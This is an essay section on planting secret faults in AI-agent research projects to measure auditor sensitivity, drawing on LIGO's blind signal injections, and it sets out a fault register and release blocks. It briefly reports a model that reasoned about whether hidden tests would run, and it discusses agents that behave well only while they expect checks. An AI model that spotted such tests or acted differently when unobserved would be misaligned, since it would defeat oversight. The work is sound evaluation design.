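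On 16 September 2010 the LIGO detectors and Virgo, their partner in Italy, recorded a fake signal that had been injected as a test. It looked like two dense stars or black holes spiralling into each other. The scientists called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They alerted telescopes around the world, and they estimated that noise would imitate such a signal about once in 7,000 years. After six months of checking, they had a paper ready that announced the discovery. They learned that the signal was an injection on 14 March 2011, when the leaders of the collaboration opened "the envelope" at a meeting in Arcadia, California.

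The analysts found an earlier injection, made in September 2007, but did not think the evidence was strong enough to claim a discovery.

A few blind injections cannot measure a detection rate, so LIGO's scientists measure it by openly adding large numbers of simulated signals to the data in software. The blind injections tested whether several hundred people would notice a signal, doubt it for the right reasons and agree on what to publish, which the simulations could not test. Planted-fault testing could similarly use many mutants in an open test to measure sensitivity and a few secret ones to check that the auditor works as well in real audits.

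Because of the secrecy, analysts spent months on an event that had not happened, and astronomers outside the collaboration used telescope time on it. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, many members suspected another injection, and the leaders had to confirm that there had been none.

### Planting faults in live research

A laboratory that produces 1,000 agent projects a year could plant faults in 20 of them without revealing which. If the auditor catches 16, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. That interval is too wide to rank auditors, but it would show that something was wrong if the open test had given 98%. Planting 100 faults would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87% at the same catch rate, but it would disrupt a tenth of the laboratory's work.

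Evaluators can also plant opportunities in live projects, which brings the share of tests the agent recognises closer to the share of real projects it mistakes for tests. This does not make an agent behave the same when nobody is checking. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. An agent that expects checks everywhere may behave well everywhere. That is good for the research, but the measured rate then applies only while the agent expects the checks to continue.

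The people involved should know that faults may be planted, as LIGO's scientists did. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel a few patches with deliberate flaws to see whether the maintainers would catch them. The maintainers had not agreed to be tested. In 2021 the kernel's developers banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Telling people that unspecified faults may turn up during the year barely weakens the test, because they still cannot tell which project has one. Journals and their reviewers never agreed to take part, so the faults must not reach them.

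### Keeping planted faults out of published results

A planted fault can be harder to contain than the artificial gravitational-wave signal LIGO injected, which affected a short stretch of data at a known time. A leak planted in an agent's training file changes the model, the results and the paper, and other agents may copy the file into their own projects before anybody removes it.

The laboratory cannot rely on the audit to keep planted faults out of publication. An auditor that catches 83% of planted faults would miss three or four of the 20 in the laboratory's live projects, and those would go on to be published. The laboratory needs a register of every planted fault and a rule that no project on it is released until someone has restored the clean version, whatever the auditor concluded.

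An entry could extend the answer key described earlier:

```
project:         run 412
fault:           key sealed; digest 51be... published 3 March
planted:         3 March, in a separate copy
clean version:   digest a07d..., stored and tested
key holders:     two named people, neither an auditor
files affected:  train.csv, model, results, paper
copied to:       run 430 (blocked), run 433 (blocked)
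remove by:       31 March
status:          ACTIVE - do not release
```

The published digest commits the experimenter to the answer key without revealing it, because any later change to the key would produce a different digest. This stops the experimenter from deciding after the audit that a missed fault was never a fault. The key should include a random string so that nobody can find its contents by guessing them and comparing digests. The auditor and the agent must not be able to read the status line, or they would know which projects to examine.

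The tool that plants the fault should write the register entry first and plant the fault only if that succeeds, because someone filling in the register by hand will eventually forget an entry. Barnes warns that mutants can interfere with each other when testers make them in the same branch of a project, and suggests giving each its own working copy. This also makes removal simpler, because the clean version never contained the fault. In a live test the audited copy has to look like the real one, so the register must record which is which.

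Before release, a program compares the project's files with the digests of all the altered files and blocks any match. The program will not recognise a file that an agent copied and then changed, so the register also has to track which projects took data from which. The laboratory should test the block itself. When Waks and Glocker tested the approval gates in their own system, the system refused 11 of 14 unauthorised steps. The test never reached the other three, so it did not show whether their gates work.

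If a fault does get out, the register shows which papers contain it and what the correct results were, so the laboratory can publish a correction within days. When an auditor finds something alarming in a project, the key holders should also be able to check whether anyone planted it, which is what LIGO's members asked about their signal in 2015. If nobody planted it, the laboratory has a natural fault to deal with. The key holders should answer only after the auditor has recorded its finding, because otherwise the auditor would learn which faults were planted while the test was still running.
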